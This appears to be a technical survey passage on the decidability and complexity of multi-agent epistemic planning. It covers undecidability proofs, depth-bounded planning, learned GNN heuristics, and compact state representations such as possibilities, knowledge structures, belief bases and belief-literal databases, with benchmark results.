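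### When a program can decide whether a plan exists

Bolander and Andersen proved in 2011 that plan existence is undecidable in general. They translated Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into planning tasks. The epistemic state encodes the machine's tape, the actions carry out steps of its computation, and the goal is true when the machine has halted. An algorithm for plan existence could therefore decide whether any computation halts, which Turing proved impossible in 1936. The preconditions in these tasks have modal depth 1, and the actions change facts as well as beliefs.

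In 2013 Aucher and Bolander showed that the problem is still undecidable if actions can't change facts. They encoded two-counter machines, which store only two whole numbers and can add 1 to either, subtract 1 from either or check whether either is 0. These machines can compute anything a Turing machine can. The proof places no limit on the modal depth of the preconditions.

In the same year Yu, Wen and Liu found a large decidable class, in which all preconditions and postconditions are purely factual, with no K or B. The coordinated attack belongs to this class even though its state space is infinite. An action whose conditions have depth k can make a difference between two states matter even if it was k levels too deep to matter before. Purely factual actions have depth 0, so they can't do this. If the goal has depth d, the planner can therefore treat all states that agree up to depth d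 as the same state. This leaves only finitely many states, so planning is decidable.

"Finitely many" can be an enormous number, however. In *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning*, Bolander and colleagues count the possibilities. Suppose there are p facts and a agents, and let S_h be the maximum number of states that differ at depth h or less. At depth 0 only the facts count, so S_0 = 2^p. At each further level, an agent can have access to any set of the possibilities one level down, so

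S_h = 2^(p + a·S_(h−1)).

With one fact and two agents, there are 2 possible states at depth 0, 32 at depth 1 and 2^65, about 37 billion billion, at depth 2. Each level of depth adds another exponential, so planning with purely factual conditions takes up to (d+1)-fold exponential time for a goal of depth d, written (d+1)-EXPTIME. That is ordinary exponential time for a goal that is only about facts, and up to doubly exponential time for a goal of depth 1.

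In 2016 Charrier, Maubert and Schwarzentruber narrowed the gap from both sides. If actions have purely factual preconditions and change no facts, the problem is PSPACE-complete, like classical planning. In such tasks, the order of the actions doesn't affect the result, and repeating an action beyond a certain number of times doesn't affect whether the goal holds. A program therefore only has to work out how often to use each action. But with preconditions of depth 2, the problem is undecidable even without factual change, and even with a single agent if the accessibility relation is unrestricted. The proof represents each counter as a chain of worlds. An action adds 1 by making two linked copies of one world in the chain, which lengthens the chain by one.

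Planning can be undecidable even with few agents, actions and basic facts. Lê Cong, Pinchinat and Schwarzentruber showed this in 2018 with two agents whose relations are equivalence relations, three actions and six basic facts. The actions and the goal are fixed, and only the initial state varies. That state is a chain of worlds like the one in the number puzzle, with each world representing one cell of a simple computing device.

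Bolander and colleagues (2020) explain why depths above 1 add nothing when actions can change facts. One action can record at each world, as a new fact, whether K_a p is true there. The next can use that fact to record whether K_b K_a p is true. Repeating this step reduces any deep condition to several conditions of depth 1. The case of depth-1 preconditions without factual change remained open. The paper nearly settled it by showing that the problem is undecidable if a task can combine purely factual actions with public announcements of depth 1.

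| Modal depth of preconditions | Actions can change facts | Actions change only beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Decidable (2013) | Decidable (2016: PSPACE-complete) |
| 1 | Undecidable (2011) | Undecidable (2026) |
| 2 or more | Undecidable (2011) | Undecidable (2016) |

The results in the middle column apply when an action's effects on the facts depend only on other facts. If the effects can also depend on beliefs, the problem is undecidable at every depth.

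### Depth 1 without factual change

Achilleos settled the open case in April 2026. His proof uses Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle that the logician Emil Post published in 1946. The player gets a finite set of tiles, each with one word of 0s and 1s on top and another on the bottom, and may use each tile as often as they like. The task is to lay tiles in a row so that the top and the bottom spell the same word. For example, suppose tile 1 has 01 on top and 0 on the bottom, and tile 2 has 1 on top and 11 on the bottom. Laying tile 1 and then tile 2 spells 011 on both the top and the bottom. No algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether such a row exists.

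Achilleos converts any set of tiles into a planning task that has a plan exactly when the tiling puzzle has a solution. The simplest version has one agent and places no restrictions on the accessibility relation.

1. **The initial state.** From the actual world, arrows lead to two starting worlds, one for the top row and one for the bottom. Each starting world leads to a *loop*, a 0-world and a 1-world with arrows to themselves and to each other.
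2. **Adding a tile.** There is one action for each tile, with one event for each letter on it. An event for the letter 0 can happen only at the 0-world of the loop, and likewise for 1. Product update therefore makes a copy of a loop world for each letter, and the arrows between the events put the copies in the right order. A further event copies the loop itself, which now comes after the new letters and can supply letters for the next tile.
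3. **Switching.** Another action deletes the loops. This leaves two chains of worlds that spell the top word and the bottom word.
4. **Removing letters.** The action "remove 0" deletes the last world of each chain if that world stands for a 0, and "remove 1" does the same for a 1. If a chain ends in the wrong letter or has no letters left, the action marks it as failed, and no later action can undo this.
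5. **The goal.** The planner has laid at least one tile, and both chains have shrunk to their starting worlds without failing.

In the example, the plan is to add tile 1, add tile 2, switch, and then remove the letters 1, 1 and 0 in that order. The plan removes letters from the end, so the removals spell the common word backwards. If the words differ, at some point no removal fits both chains.

A precondition of depth 1 can depend only on the facts at a world and at the worlds directly accessible from it, whereas preconditions in the 2016 proof could depend on worlds one step further away. Achilleos works around this limit by attaching marker worlds. For example, during the first stage, the last letter of each chain has an arrow to a world marked "end", so an event's precondition can identify the last letter without following the chain. A marker also controls the switch from adding tiles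 to removing them. A tile can be added only while the actual world has an arrow to a world marked "stage 1", and switching deletes that world. Since no action changes any facts, no accessible world can be marked "stage 1" after that, so the planner can never return to adding tiles.

The agent's relation in this version isn't even reflexive, so it is not a plausible model of knowledge. But the result also holds for two or more agents whose relations are equivalence relations. Arrows then run in both directions, so a chain no longer has a direction. Achilleos restores the direction by alternating between the agents' links, as in the number puzzle, and by putting a separator between letters. He also gives the worlds separate copies of the markers, because two worlds linked to the same marker by the same agent would also be linked to each other. Since equivalence relations are serial, transitive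 and Euclidean, tasks of this kind are also tasks about KD45 belief.

With a single agent, planning is undecidable if the agent's relation is reflexive and transitive, as in Hintikka's S4, or reflexive and symmetric. It is NP-complete, and therefore decidable, if the relation is Euclidean, which corresponds to negative introspection (axiom 5), a principle many philosophers reject. For S5, planning is decidable because a contracted state has at most one world per valuation, so an action that changes no facts can only delete worlds. Every useful step deletes at least one world, so a plan never needs more steps than the initial state has worlds. With two agents, negative introspection no longer makes planning decidable.

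### Tasks that stay manageable

Undecidability is a property of a whole class of tasks, and many tasks in an undecidable class are easy. Achilleos suggests that modal depth may be the wrong measure of difficulty. All the tile actions rely on events with overlapping preconditions, so several events can happen in the same world and product update can make several copies of that world.

An action is *separable* if no two of its events can happen in the same world. Each world then has at most one copy after the update, so the state never grows. The 2020 paper proves that if all the actions are separable, plan existence is NP-complete without factual change and PSPACE-complete with it, no matter how deep the preconditions are. Public announcements are separable because they have only one event. Anne's open look at the coin is also separable, since "Anne sees heads" and "Anne sees tails" can't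 happen in the same world.

Anne's secret look isn't separable. At a heads world, "Anne sees heads" and "nothing happens" are both possible, so the update makes two copies of that world. This is why the coin state grew from two worlds to three and then to five. The copy in which nothing happens represents the situation as Bob mistakenly sees it. Requiring separable actions therefore rules out many of the interesting problems in epistemic planning, such as fetching a birthday present without the daughter noticing.

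One can also limit the length of the plan. Deciding whether a plan of at most n steps exists is PSPACE-complete for all tasks, even those in undecidable classes, when n is written in unary, so that the input size grows with n itself rather than with its number of digits. If no such plan exists, there may still be a longer one.

### Depth-bounded planning

Another approach is for the planner to ignore beliefs nested more deeply than some bound b. There are infinitely many epistemic states only because nesting has no limit, so this leaves finitely many. *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Burigana and Montali, KR 2025) gives an algorithm for this. After each action, the planner replaces the state with its canonical b-contraction, a smallest structure that satisfies the same formulas up to depth b.

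The difficulty is that such a contraction can discard information that a later precondition needs, since each action with conditions of depth d can cost d levels of agreement. The planner therefore keeps track of how deep the agreement with the true state still goes:

1. Set b to the modal depth of the goal, and contract the initial state to depth b.
2. Search forwards, breadth-first. In each state, consider only actions whose conditions are no deeper than the remaining depth.
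3. If no contraction so far has lost any information, apply the action and keep the remaining depth at b. Otherwise, subtract the depth of the action's conditions from the remaining depth.
4. Drop the new state if its remaining depth is less than the depth of the goal. Otherwise, contract it to the remaining depth and continue.
5. If the search ends without a plan, increase b by 1 and start again.

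The algorithm is *sound*, meaning that every plan it returns works. It evaluates the goal only in states that agree with the true state at least up to the depth of the goal, so the goal has the same truth value in both.

Bolander and colleagues also prove a form of completeness. Suppose there is a plan with u steps, the actions' conditions have depth at most c, and the goal has depth o. Each step uses up at most c levels, and o levels must remain at the end, so the search finds a plan if b is at least cu + o. For a plan with five steps, conditions of depth 1 and a goal of depth 2, b = 7 is enough. If all the conditions are purely factual, b need not exceed the goal's depth.

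The algorithm reaches the right value of b only if its search at every smaller value ends. Skipping states it has already seen guarantees this, because there are only finitely many contracted states for each b. Otherwise, the search could loop forever at a value that is too low. For a fixed b, the version that skips repeated states runs in (b+1)-EXPTIME. This is consistent with the undecidability results because the algorithm can go on increasing b forever if a task has no plan.

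The two secret looks at the coin are a small example of the method. The looks have purely factual preconditions, and the goal, that both agents know which side is up and each believes the other doesn't, has depth 2. With b = 2, contraction reduces the final state from five worlds to four. The heads world where nobody has looked is two steps from the actual world, and at that distance only its facts matter, so another heads world can replace it.

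The savings can be much larger. In a domain called Switches, which Bolander and colleagues designed to illustrate the algorithm, one agent has to turn on n switches, each supervised by a different agent. Only the agent and that switch's supervisor notice when a switch is turned on, and the others believe nothing has happened. The goal is that all the switches are on, so it has depth 0. With b = 0, every state contracts to a single world, and the task becomes classical planning. A planner that uses ordinary contraction has to keep track of the agents' false beliefs, which become more complicated with every switch.

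In the 2024 version of the paper, the depth-bounded planner took 16 seconds for eight switches, and a breadth-first planner with ordinary contraction took 5 minutes. For nine switches, the depth-bounded planner took 3 minutes, and the other had not finished after 30. The depth-bounded planner's time rose so sharply because the version tested did not recognise states it had already reached. Eight switches have only 256 combinations of on and off, but they can be turned on in 40,320 different orders.

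The goal in Switches doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, so Switches can't show how much the method helps when a plan depends on what agents believe about each other. The depth-bounded planner was also consistently faster on standard problems from the literature. It generally computed about as many states as the other planner, so its speed advantage seems to come from smaller states, not a shorter search. But the other planner was a simple baseline, not an established planner.

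In the 2025 version, Bolander and colleagues compare a new planner, DAEDALUS, with *EFP 2.0*, the 2020 version of the Epistemic Forward Planner, which can also store states in a format other than Kripke structures. They report that DAEDALUS performs better on several benchmarks. This is a stronger test than the one against the baseline, but the two planners differ in more than their contraction method, so the test can't show on its own how much of the improvement comes from limiting the depth.

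### Learned estimates of the distance to the goal

Depth-bounded planning makes each state smaller but doesn't guide the search. A heuristic leaves the states unchanged and helps the planner choose which to explore first. H-EFP, an extension of the Epistemic Forward Planner, derives its estimates from a planning graph, a rough layer-by-layer approximation of what could become true after each further action. *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics*, by Giovanni Briglia, Francesco Fabiano and Stefano Mariani, describes a planner called deep, which instead uses a graph neural network trained to estimate the distance to the goal.

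The network takes the Kripke structure itself as input. Each world starts with some numbers that describe it, and each arrow has a label that identifies the agent. The network then updates all the worlds' numbers in several rounds. If h_v is the list of numbers for world v, one round replaces it with

φ(h_v, Σ_u ψ(h_v, h_u, e_uv)),

where the sum runs over the neighbouring worlds u, and e_uv is the label of the arrow between u and v. The functions φ and ψ are small neural networks, which training adjusts. Because the agent's label is part of the sum, Anne's arrow and Bob's arrow to the same world can have different effects. After k rounds, a world's numbers depend only on worlds at most k arrows away, which is also as far as a formula of depth k can reach. Finally, the network condenses the results into a single description of the state, from which it estimates the distance to the goal.

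The starting numbers for each world need some thought, because several worlds can have the same facts. Briglia and colleagues compared three options:

| Starting numbers | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The order in which the planner first met the world | Cheapest to compute | The same world can have different numbers in different runs |
| A hash, which scrambles the world's facts and a counter for repeated copies into one number | The same in every run | Worlds that differ in a single fact can have unrelated numbers |
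| A list with a 1 or 0 for each fact, plus the counter | Keeps most of the information | Larger, slower and needs more training data |

The hash worked best in tests. The graph also includes the goal as extra nodes. Without them, the network would learn distances to only one goal and would not work for any other.

To produce training data, the planner explores small problems depth-first up to a fixed limit. When it finds a goal state, it works backwards and labels each state on the way with its distance from the nearest goal. Every state is a training example, so one run can yield tens of thousands. The planner then uses the trained network to choose which state to examine next. A bad estimate can waste time, but it can't produce a wrong plan because the planner still checks the goal in the Kripke structure.

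Briglia and colleagues tested the planner deep against standard baselines on several benchmarks and report that the learned estimates improve scalability. The planner has to run the network on every new state, which breadth-first search does not, so examining fewer states does not by itself improve scalability.

The network is trained on searches that reached a goal within a fixed number of steps, so it has to extrapolate for states further from a goal, where blind search is least practical. If a task has no plan, a good search order doesn't help. The heuristic also doesn't shrink the states. The planner still has to compute every successor as a Kripke structure, and as these structures grow with the length of the plan, so does the graph the network has to process.

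## Representations used in place of explicit Kripke structures

A planner can use a Kripke structure as its semantics while storing something else, as long as it can work out from what it stores whether a precondition or goal is true. *Comprehensive Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning* (2021) calls pointed Kripke structures the classical semantics for epistemic logic, but several planners and model checkers don't list worlds and arrows in memory. Some of their formats are equivalent to Kripke structures, so only their size and speed need comparing. Others can't represent certain beliefs, but their states are much simpler.

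### Possibilities

In a Kripke structure a world is just a label, and the valuation and the relations hold all the information about it. Jelle Gerbrandy and Willem Groeneveld proposed in 1997 to put this information into the world itself. A *possibility* u gives each basic fact p a truth value u(p), and each agent i a set u(i) of possibilities, namely those that i considers possible. The clause for belief is:

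u ⊨ B_i φ if and only if v ⊨ φ for every v in u(i).

To evaluate "Anne believes that Bob believes p" at u, a program goes to each v in u(a), then to each member of v(b), and checks p there, just as it would by following arrows in a Kripke structure.

Before anyone looks at the coin there are two possibilities, h and t, and h(a), h(b), t(a) and t(b) all equal {h, t}. The definition of h therefore mentions h. Ordinary set theory forbids this circularity, but Peter Aczel's theory of *non-well-founded sets* allows it. A computer can also store such a structure, since a record can contain a pointer to itself.

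Two possibilities with the same facts and the same sets are the same possibility. In *DELPHIC*, Burigana, Felli and Montali (2023) extend a result of Gerbrandy and Groeneveld to show that two epistemic states correspond to the same possibilities exactly when they are bisimilar. The translation preserves the truth value of every formula of the basic language, but it can change what is distributed knowledge. In the structure where a coin shows heads exactly when Anne's and Bob's cards match, the two heads worlds become a single possibility, and it is no longer distributed knowledge that the coin shows heads.

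The practical advantage of possibilities is that a planner can reuse them. When Anne looks at the coin in secret, product update pairs h and t with the event "nothing happens" and so creates copies of both. On possibilities, the corresponding operation is *union update*. Combining h with "nothing happens" gives h again, because this event has no real precondition, changes no facts, and is the only event anyone considers possible when it happens. Anne's look therefore adds just one possibility, u, with u(a) = {u} and u(b) = {h, t}. Bob's secret look then adds two more:

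- w, the new actual one, with w(a) = {u} and w(b) = {v};
- v, with v(a) = {h, t} and v(b) = {v}.

The three states along the coin plan share five possibilities, whereas a planner that stores each state as a separate structure needs 2 + 3 + 5 = 10 worlds.

EFP 2.0 can search over possibilities, but only with the kinds of action that mA* provides. DELPHIC handles all event models. It describes an event in the same way as a possibility, but with formulas for the precondition and effects in place of truth values. To test the format, Burigana and colleagues wrote two breadth-first planners that differ mainly in the update operation. In one benchmark, two agents walk along a corridor of rooms and tell each other where the boxes are. The time limit was ten minutes.

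| Plan length | Possibilities | Kripke structures |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 s | 3.6 s |
| 6 | 9.4 s | 25.4 s |
| 7 | 66.3 s | 254.5 s |
| 8 | Timed out | Timed out |

In another example, a five-step plan took 15 possibilities or 126 worlds. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of possibilities, because the Kripke-based planner did not contract its states. The DELPHIC planner does not merge equal possibilities automatically either. It names each one after the step, the earlier possibility and the event that produced it, so equal possibilities with different histories get different names. In the worst case, no possibility can be reused and both formats grow equally fast.

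### Boolean formulas in place of lists of worlds

In the muddy children puzzle with 40 children, the initial Kripke structure has 2⁴⁰ worlds, more than a trillion. van Benthem, van Eijck and colleagues (2016), in *Symbolic Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, describe such a structure without listing its worlds. Their *knowledge structure* is a tuple (V, θ, O_1, ..., O_n), where

- V is a finite set of variables, each true or false;
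- θ, the *state law*, is a formula over V without K operators;
- O_i is the set of variables that agent i observes.

The worlds are the assignments of truth values to the variables in V that make the formula θ true. Agent i can't tell two worlds apart if they agree on all the variables in O_i, the set of variables that i observes. For the muddy children, V has one variable per child, θ is a tautology, and each child observes every variable except their own. The father's announcement changes only θ, which becomes "at least one child is muddy".

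To evaluate a formula, the program SMCDEL translates it into one without K operators. Agent i knows ψ if ψ is true whatever values the variables that i doesn't observe take, as long as θ holds. So K_i ψ becomes

∀(V ∖ O_i)(θ → ψ′),

where ψ′ is the translation of ψ. The expression ∀p χ is short for the conjunction of χ with p set to true and χ with p set to false.

After Anne openly looks at the coin, V is {p}, θ is a tautology, O_a is {p} and O_b is empty. Anne observes every variable, so K_a p becomes p. Bob observes none, so K_b K_a p becomes ∀p p, which is false because p can be false. "Bob knows that Anne knows whether the coin shows heads" becomes ∀p(p ∨ ¬p), which is true.

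Observed variables always give equivalence relations. For belief, each agent instead has a formula Ω_i over the variables and a second, primed copy of them. World w has an arrow to v if Ω_i is true when the unprimed variables describe w and the primed ones describe v. If two worlds have the same facts, an extra variable has to tell them apart. In the final state of the coin plan, let q be true where Anne has looked and r where Bob has:

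- θ = (q → p) ∧ (r → p)
- Ω_a = (q ↔ q′) ∧ ¬r′
- Ω_b = (r ↔ r′) ∧ ¬q′

Exactly five assignments satisfy θ, one for each of the five worlds, and the encoding loses no information. In the actual world all three variables are true. Anne's formula requires q to stay true and r to be false, which correctly leaves only the world where she alone has looked.

van Benthem and colleagues prove that every finite Kripke structure with equivalence relations has an equivalent knowledge structure, and vice versa. They also encode event models symbolically, and *Towards Symbolic Factual Change in DEL* (2019) adds actions that change facts.

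SMCDEL stores θ as a *binary decision diagram*, a flowchart that checks the variables in a fixed order and has its identical parts merged. In the 2016 tests, it solved the muddy children puzzle for 40 children in under a second, whereas DEMO-S5, a model checker that lists the worlds, soon became unusable as the number of children grew. When SMCDEL had to translate a Kripke structure first, it was slower than DEMO-S5 for small groups and only slightly faster from nine children on. Most of the speedup therefore comes from not listing the worlds.

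Decision diagrams can also be slower than explicit Kripke structures. In the Sum and Product puzzle, one person knows the sum of two numbers, another knows their product, and both have to work out the numbers. DEMO-S5, which uses explicit structures, solved it in under a second. SMCDEL, which uses decision diagrams, took nearly two seconds, probably because decision diagrams for multiplication are large.

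Another test of SMCDEL was a problem close to planning. Anne and Bob each hold three of seven cards, and Crow holds the last one. Anne has to announce a list of five possible hands that lets Bob work out her hand without letting Crow learn who holds any of the other six cards. SMCDEL checked all 46,376 candidate announcements and found the 60 safe ones in about 160 seconds.

### Why the compact form makes checking harder

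Model checking takes polynomial time on an explicit Kripke structure. It is PSPACE-complete on a knowledge structure, even without announcements. *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking* (Behnke, Gattinger and colleagues, 2025) proves this using *quantified Boolean formulas*, such as "for every value of x there is a value of y that makes ψ true". Deciding whether such a formula is true is the standard PSPACE-complete problem.

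Evaluating a quantified Boolean formula such as ∀x∃y ψ can be turned into a question about knowledge. Let θ be a tautology, so that every truth assignment is a state, and suppose agent 1 observes every variable except x and agent 2 every variable except y. Then K_1 ¬K_2 ¬ψ means that for every x, agent 2 considers some y possible that makes ψ true, so it is equivalent to ∀x∃y ψ. We can handle more quantifiers by adding agents and knowledge operators, so model checking is at least as hard as evaluating quantified Boolean formulas.

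This doesn't contradict the polynomial bound for Kripke structures, because that bound is in terms of the length of the list of worlds, which can be exponentially longer than the knowledge structure.

The choice of algorithm is a trade-off between time and memory. Behnke and colleagues give one that goes through the assignments one at a time, which needs little memory but can take exponential time. SMCDEL avoids this by building diagrams, which can be very large. If the variables are in the order p₁, p₂, and so on, announcing (p₁ ∧ p_{n+1}) ∨ ... ∨ (p_n ∧ p_{2n}) can require 2ⁿ⁺¹ nodes, over two million for n = 20. Behnke and colleagues recommend writing a scenario directly in the compact form, since building the Kripke structure first uses the memory that the compact form is meant to save.

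A relation can also be represented by a *mental program*, which gives instructions for changing the current assignment. For an agent who observes only p, the program sets every other variable to an arbitrary value. Some relations with short programs need exponentially large diagrams, and neither format is always the better choice.

### Belief bases

Lorini's belief bases are another compact representation. The formulas an agent explicitly believes determine which worlds are accessible to it, so the program computes the arrows only when needed. These formulas can be about other agents' bases, so a state has to include a base for each agent as well as a valuation.

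"Anne believes that Bob believes p" therefore has two readings. For explicit belief, the program checks whether Anne's base contains the formula "Bob explicitly believes p". For implicit belief, it takes Bob's base in each state where Anne's base is true and checks whether p is true in every state that satisfies Bob's base.

Checking implicit beliefs is PSPACE-hard because a small base can leave exponentially many states accessible. A quantified formula shows how this works. Suppose Bob's base can contain only x and ¬x, and Anne's base contains two statements:

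- Bob's base contains x exactly if x is true.
- Bob's base contains ¬x exactly if x is false.

Nothing in Anne's base restricts x or y, so both values of x occur in the states she considers possible. In each of these states, Bob has a correct belief about x and no belief about y. So "Anne believes that Bob considers ψ possible" is true exactly when for every value of x there is a value of y that makes ψ true. A third agent whose base records the values of x and y can express the next quantifier, and so on. The bases stay short, while the number of states doubles with every variable.

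Belief bases define a Kripke structure, so they are more an encoding of one than an alternative to it. But the modeller can change the accessibility relation only by changing the formulas in the bases. The definition doesn't guarantee introspection. If Anne's base contains only p, her base is empty in some of the states accessible to her, so she believes p without believing that she explicitly believes it. Axiom 4 requires an additional condition on the accessible states.

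### Databases of belief literals

The remaining formats restrict what agents can believe. *Efficient Multi-agent Epistemic Planning* (Muise, Belle and colleagues, 2021) presents a method, first published in 2015, that represents a state as a set of *restricted modal literals*. Each literal is a basic fact preceded by any sequence of negations and belief operators, up to a fixed depth. This allows "Anne believes that Bob doesn't believe p" but excludes disjunctive beliefs such as "Anne believes that p or q".

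The method treats every literal as an ordinary fact, so a classical planner can do the search. To evaluate "Anne believes that Bob believes p", the planner looks up the fact B_a B_b p. Because the planner does not interpret the belief operators, it would accept a state that contains both B_a p and B_a ¬p. As *What you get is what you see* (2019) explains, the translation therefore gives the actions extra conditional effects that enforce the laws of belief. For instance, an action that adds B_a p must also delete B_a ¬p.

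With n agents and k basic facts, there are k × (2n)ᵐ literals of depth m that begin with a belief operator. Five agents, ten facts and a maximum depth of 3 give 11,110 statements, each true or false. Another level of depth would multiply the number by about ten.

This is modest compared with the growth of Kripke structures, and it keeps the search space finite. But knowing *whether* something is true is a disjunction, so the format has trouble with ordinary situations. After Anne openly looks at the coin, Bob believes that she believes heads or believes tails, but he has no belief about which. If Anne instead looked while Bob was out of the room, and he has no idea whether she did, the state contains exactly the same literals up to depth 2. Yet Bob should ask Anne about the coin in the first case, while in the second he can't be sure she knows the answer.

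Burigana's 2025 overview describes other languages with different restrictions. Filippos Kominis and Hector Geffner also translate into classical planning. Their translation is only quadratic in size, but all agents notice every action, so nobody can look in secret. Martin Cooper and colleagues build literals from "agent i sees whether", written S_i, instead of from belief. After Anne's open look, S_a p and S_b S_a p are both true, so this format can record that Bob knows that Anne knows which side is up. But it can't store false beliefs, because knowing φ means that φ is true and the agent sees whether it is.

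Huang, Fang and colleagues (2018) write in *A General Multi-agent Epistemic Planner Based on Higher-order Belief Change* that planners which compile into classical planning are restricted to public actions and don't support disjunctive beliefs. The restriction to public actions applies to Kominis and Geffner's planner, but according to Burigana, the planner by Muise and colleagues supports private actions.

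Huang and colleagues store arbitrary KD45 formulas in a normal form instead. For each agent, this form gives a set of alternatives. The agent considers each one possible and believes that at least one of them holds. The form can therefore express disjunctive beliefs, and their planner, MEPK, can produce plans that branch on what an agent observes. But putting a formula into this form can make it exponentially longer. According to Burigana, MEPK was slower than the compilations.

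### The coin plan as a set of literals

The final state of the coin plan, after both secret looks, is easy to store in this way. With two agents, one fact and a maximum depth of 2, there are 21 statements to record, and 11 of them are true:

| Statements about | True in the final state |
|---|---|
| The coin | p |
| Beliefs about the coin | B_a p, B_b p |
| Anne's beliefs about beliefs | B_a B_a p, B_a ¬B_a ¬p, B_a ¬B_b p, B_a ¬B_b ¬p |
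| Bob's beliefs about beliefs | B_b B_b p, B_b ¬B_b ¬p, B_b ¬B_a p, B_b ¬B_a ¬p |

The goal formula isn't allowed, because "Bob knows which side is up" contains a disjunction and occurs inside one of Anne's beliefs. Given that the coin shows heads, the modeller can replace the goal with p, B_a p, B_b p and the four literals that describe what each agent thinks the other doesn't believe. Checking these formulas takes seven lookups.

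In this state, the literals determine the truth of every formula of depth 2 or less. This is because Anne and Bob each consider only one world possible, and an agent who considers only one world possible believes a disjunction only if they believe one of its parts.

The representation loses every belief deeper than the limit. In the five-world structure, Anne believes that Bob believes that she doesn't believe the coin shows heads, which has depth 3. If a later action depended on this belief, the modeller would have to raise the limit, which would increase the number of statements from 21 to 85. Literals represent secret looks surprisingly well but not the open look, even though the open look has a simpler Kripke structure.

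### Beliefs computed from what agents see

Guang Hu, Tim Miller and Nir Lipovetzky's planner stores the sequence of physical states so far and a rule for each agent that determines which variables the agent sees in a given state. It computes an agent's knowledge or beliefs only when a precondition or goal refers to them, instead of storing them. The 2019 version covered knowledge, which it treated as what the agent sees. Their 2023 extension to belief, as described in *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* (2024), turns the true sequence of states into the agent's *justified perspective*, the sequence the agent believes took place. For a variable the agent can't see now, the perspective normally uses the value the agent last saw.

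Suppose Anne and Bob both see a coin lying heads up. Bob leaves the room, and then Anne turns the coin over.

| | Start | Bob has left | Anne has turned the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Heads | Heads | Tails |
| Anne's perspective | Heads | Heads | Tails |
| Bob's perspective | Heads | Heads | Heads |
| Bob's perspective within Anne's | Heads | Heads | Heads |

To evaluate "Anne believes that Bob believes the coin shows heads", the planner computes Anne's perspective, which includes Bob's departure. It then computes Bob's perspective from Anne's, as if hers were the true sequence. Bob last saw heads, so the formula is true. Each further level of nesting requires another pass over the sequence, so deeper nesting adds little computation.

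An agent should drop a remembered value when it can see that the value no longer holds. For example, if Bob remembers a key on the table and returns to find the table empty, he should stop believing that the key is there. The planner therefore checks whether he would see the key now if it were still where he last saw it. If he would but doesn't, he drops the belief.

A perspective gives each variable at most one value at each time. So an agent can believe that the parcel is at the first post office, or have no belief about where it is, but can't believe that it is at one of the two post offices without believing which. The rule that determines what Bob sees also applies inside Anne's perspective, so she can misjudge what he sees only if she is wrong about something the rule depends on, such as where he is standing. *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* extends the approach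 to group beliefs, including common belief.

The memory needed for one plan grows by only one valuation per step. However, two sequences that end in the same physical state can leave the agents with different beliefs, so the planner can't discard a state as a repetition just because its facts match those of an earlier one.

### How far the claim about Kripke structures holds

The claim holds up well as a description of meaning. Possibilities and knowledge structures are provably equivalent to Kripke structures for the basic language, and Burigana notes that Kominis and Geffner's formalism corresponds to a fragment of dynamic epistemic logic. If the claim is about how planners store states, it is true mainly of those that accept a wide range of event models and put no fixed limit on nesting. Bolander and colleagues' depth-bounded planner, the basic planner in *plank* and one of the two modes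 of EFP 2.0 list worlds and arrows, while the compilations, MEPK and the perspective planners do not.

Restricted formats are faster only on a narrow range of problems. Burigana reports that the literal databases of Muise and colleagues were faster than EFP 2.0 on smaller instances but slower on those that needed deeper reasoning, which fits how the number of literals grows with depth.

Better encodings haven't replaced explicit worlds. In the 2025 tests in Burigana's overview, the depth-bounded planner, which uses explicit worlds, ran out of time on 31 instances and EFP 2.0 on 125. The planners differ in more than their formats, but the result shows that a planner with explicit worlds can be competitive if it keeps few of them. The largest savings, those of SMCDEL, come from model checking, and in November 2025 Burigana still listed symbolic methods among the ideas not yet tried in epistemic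 planning.
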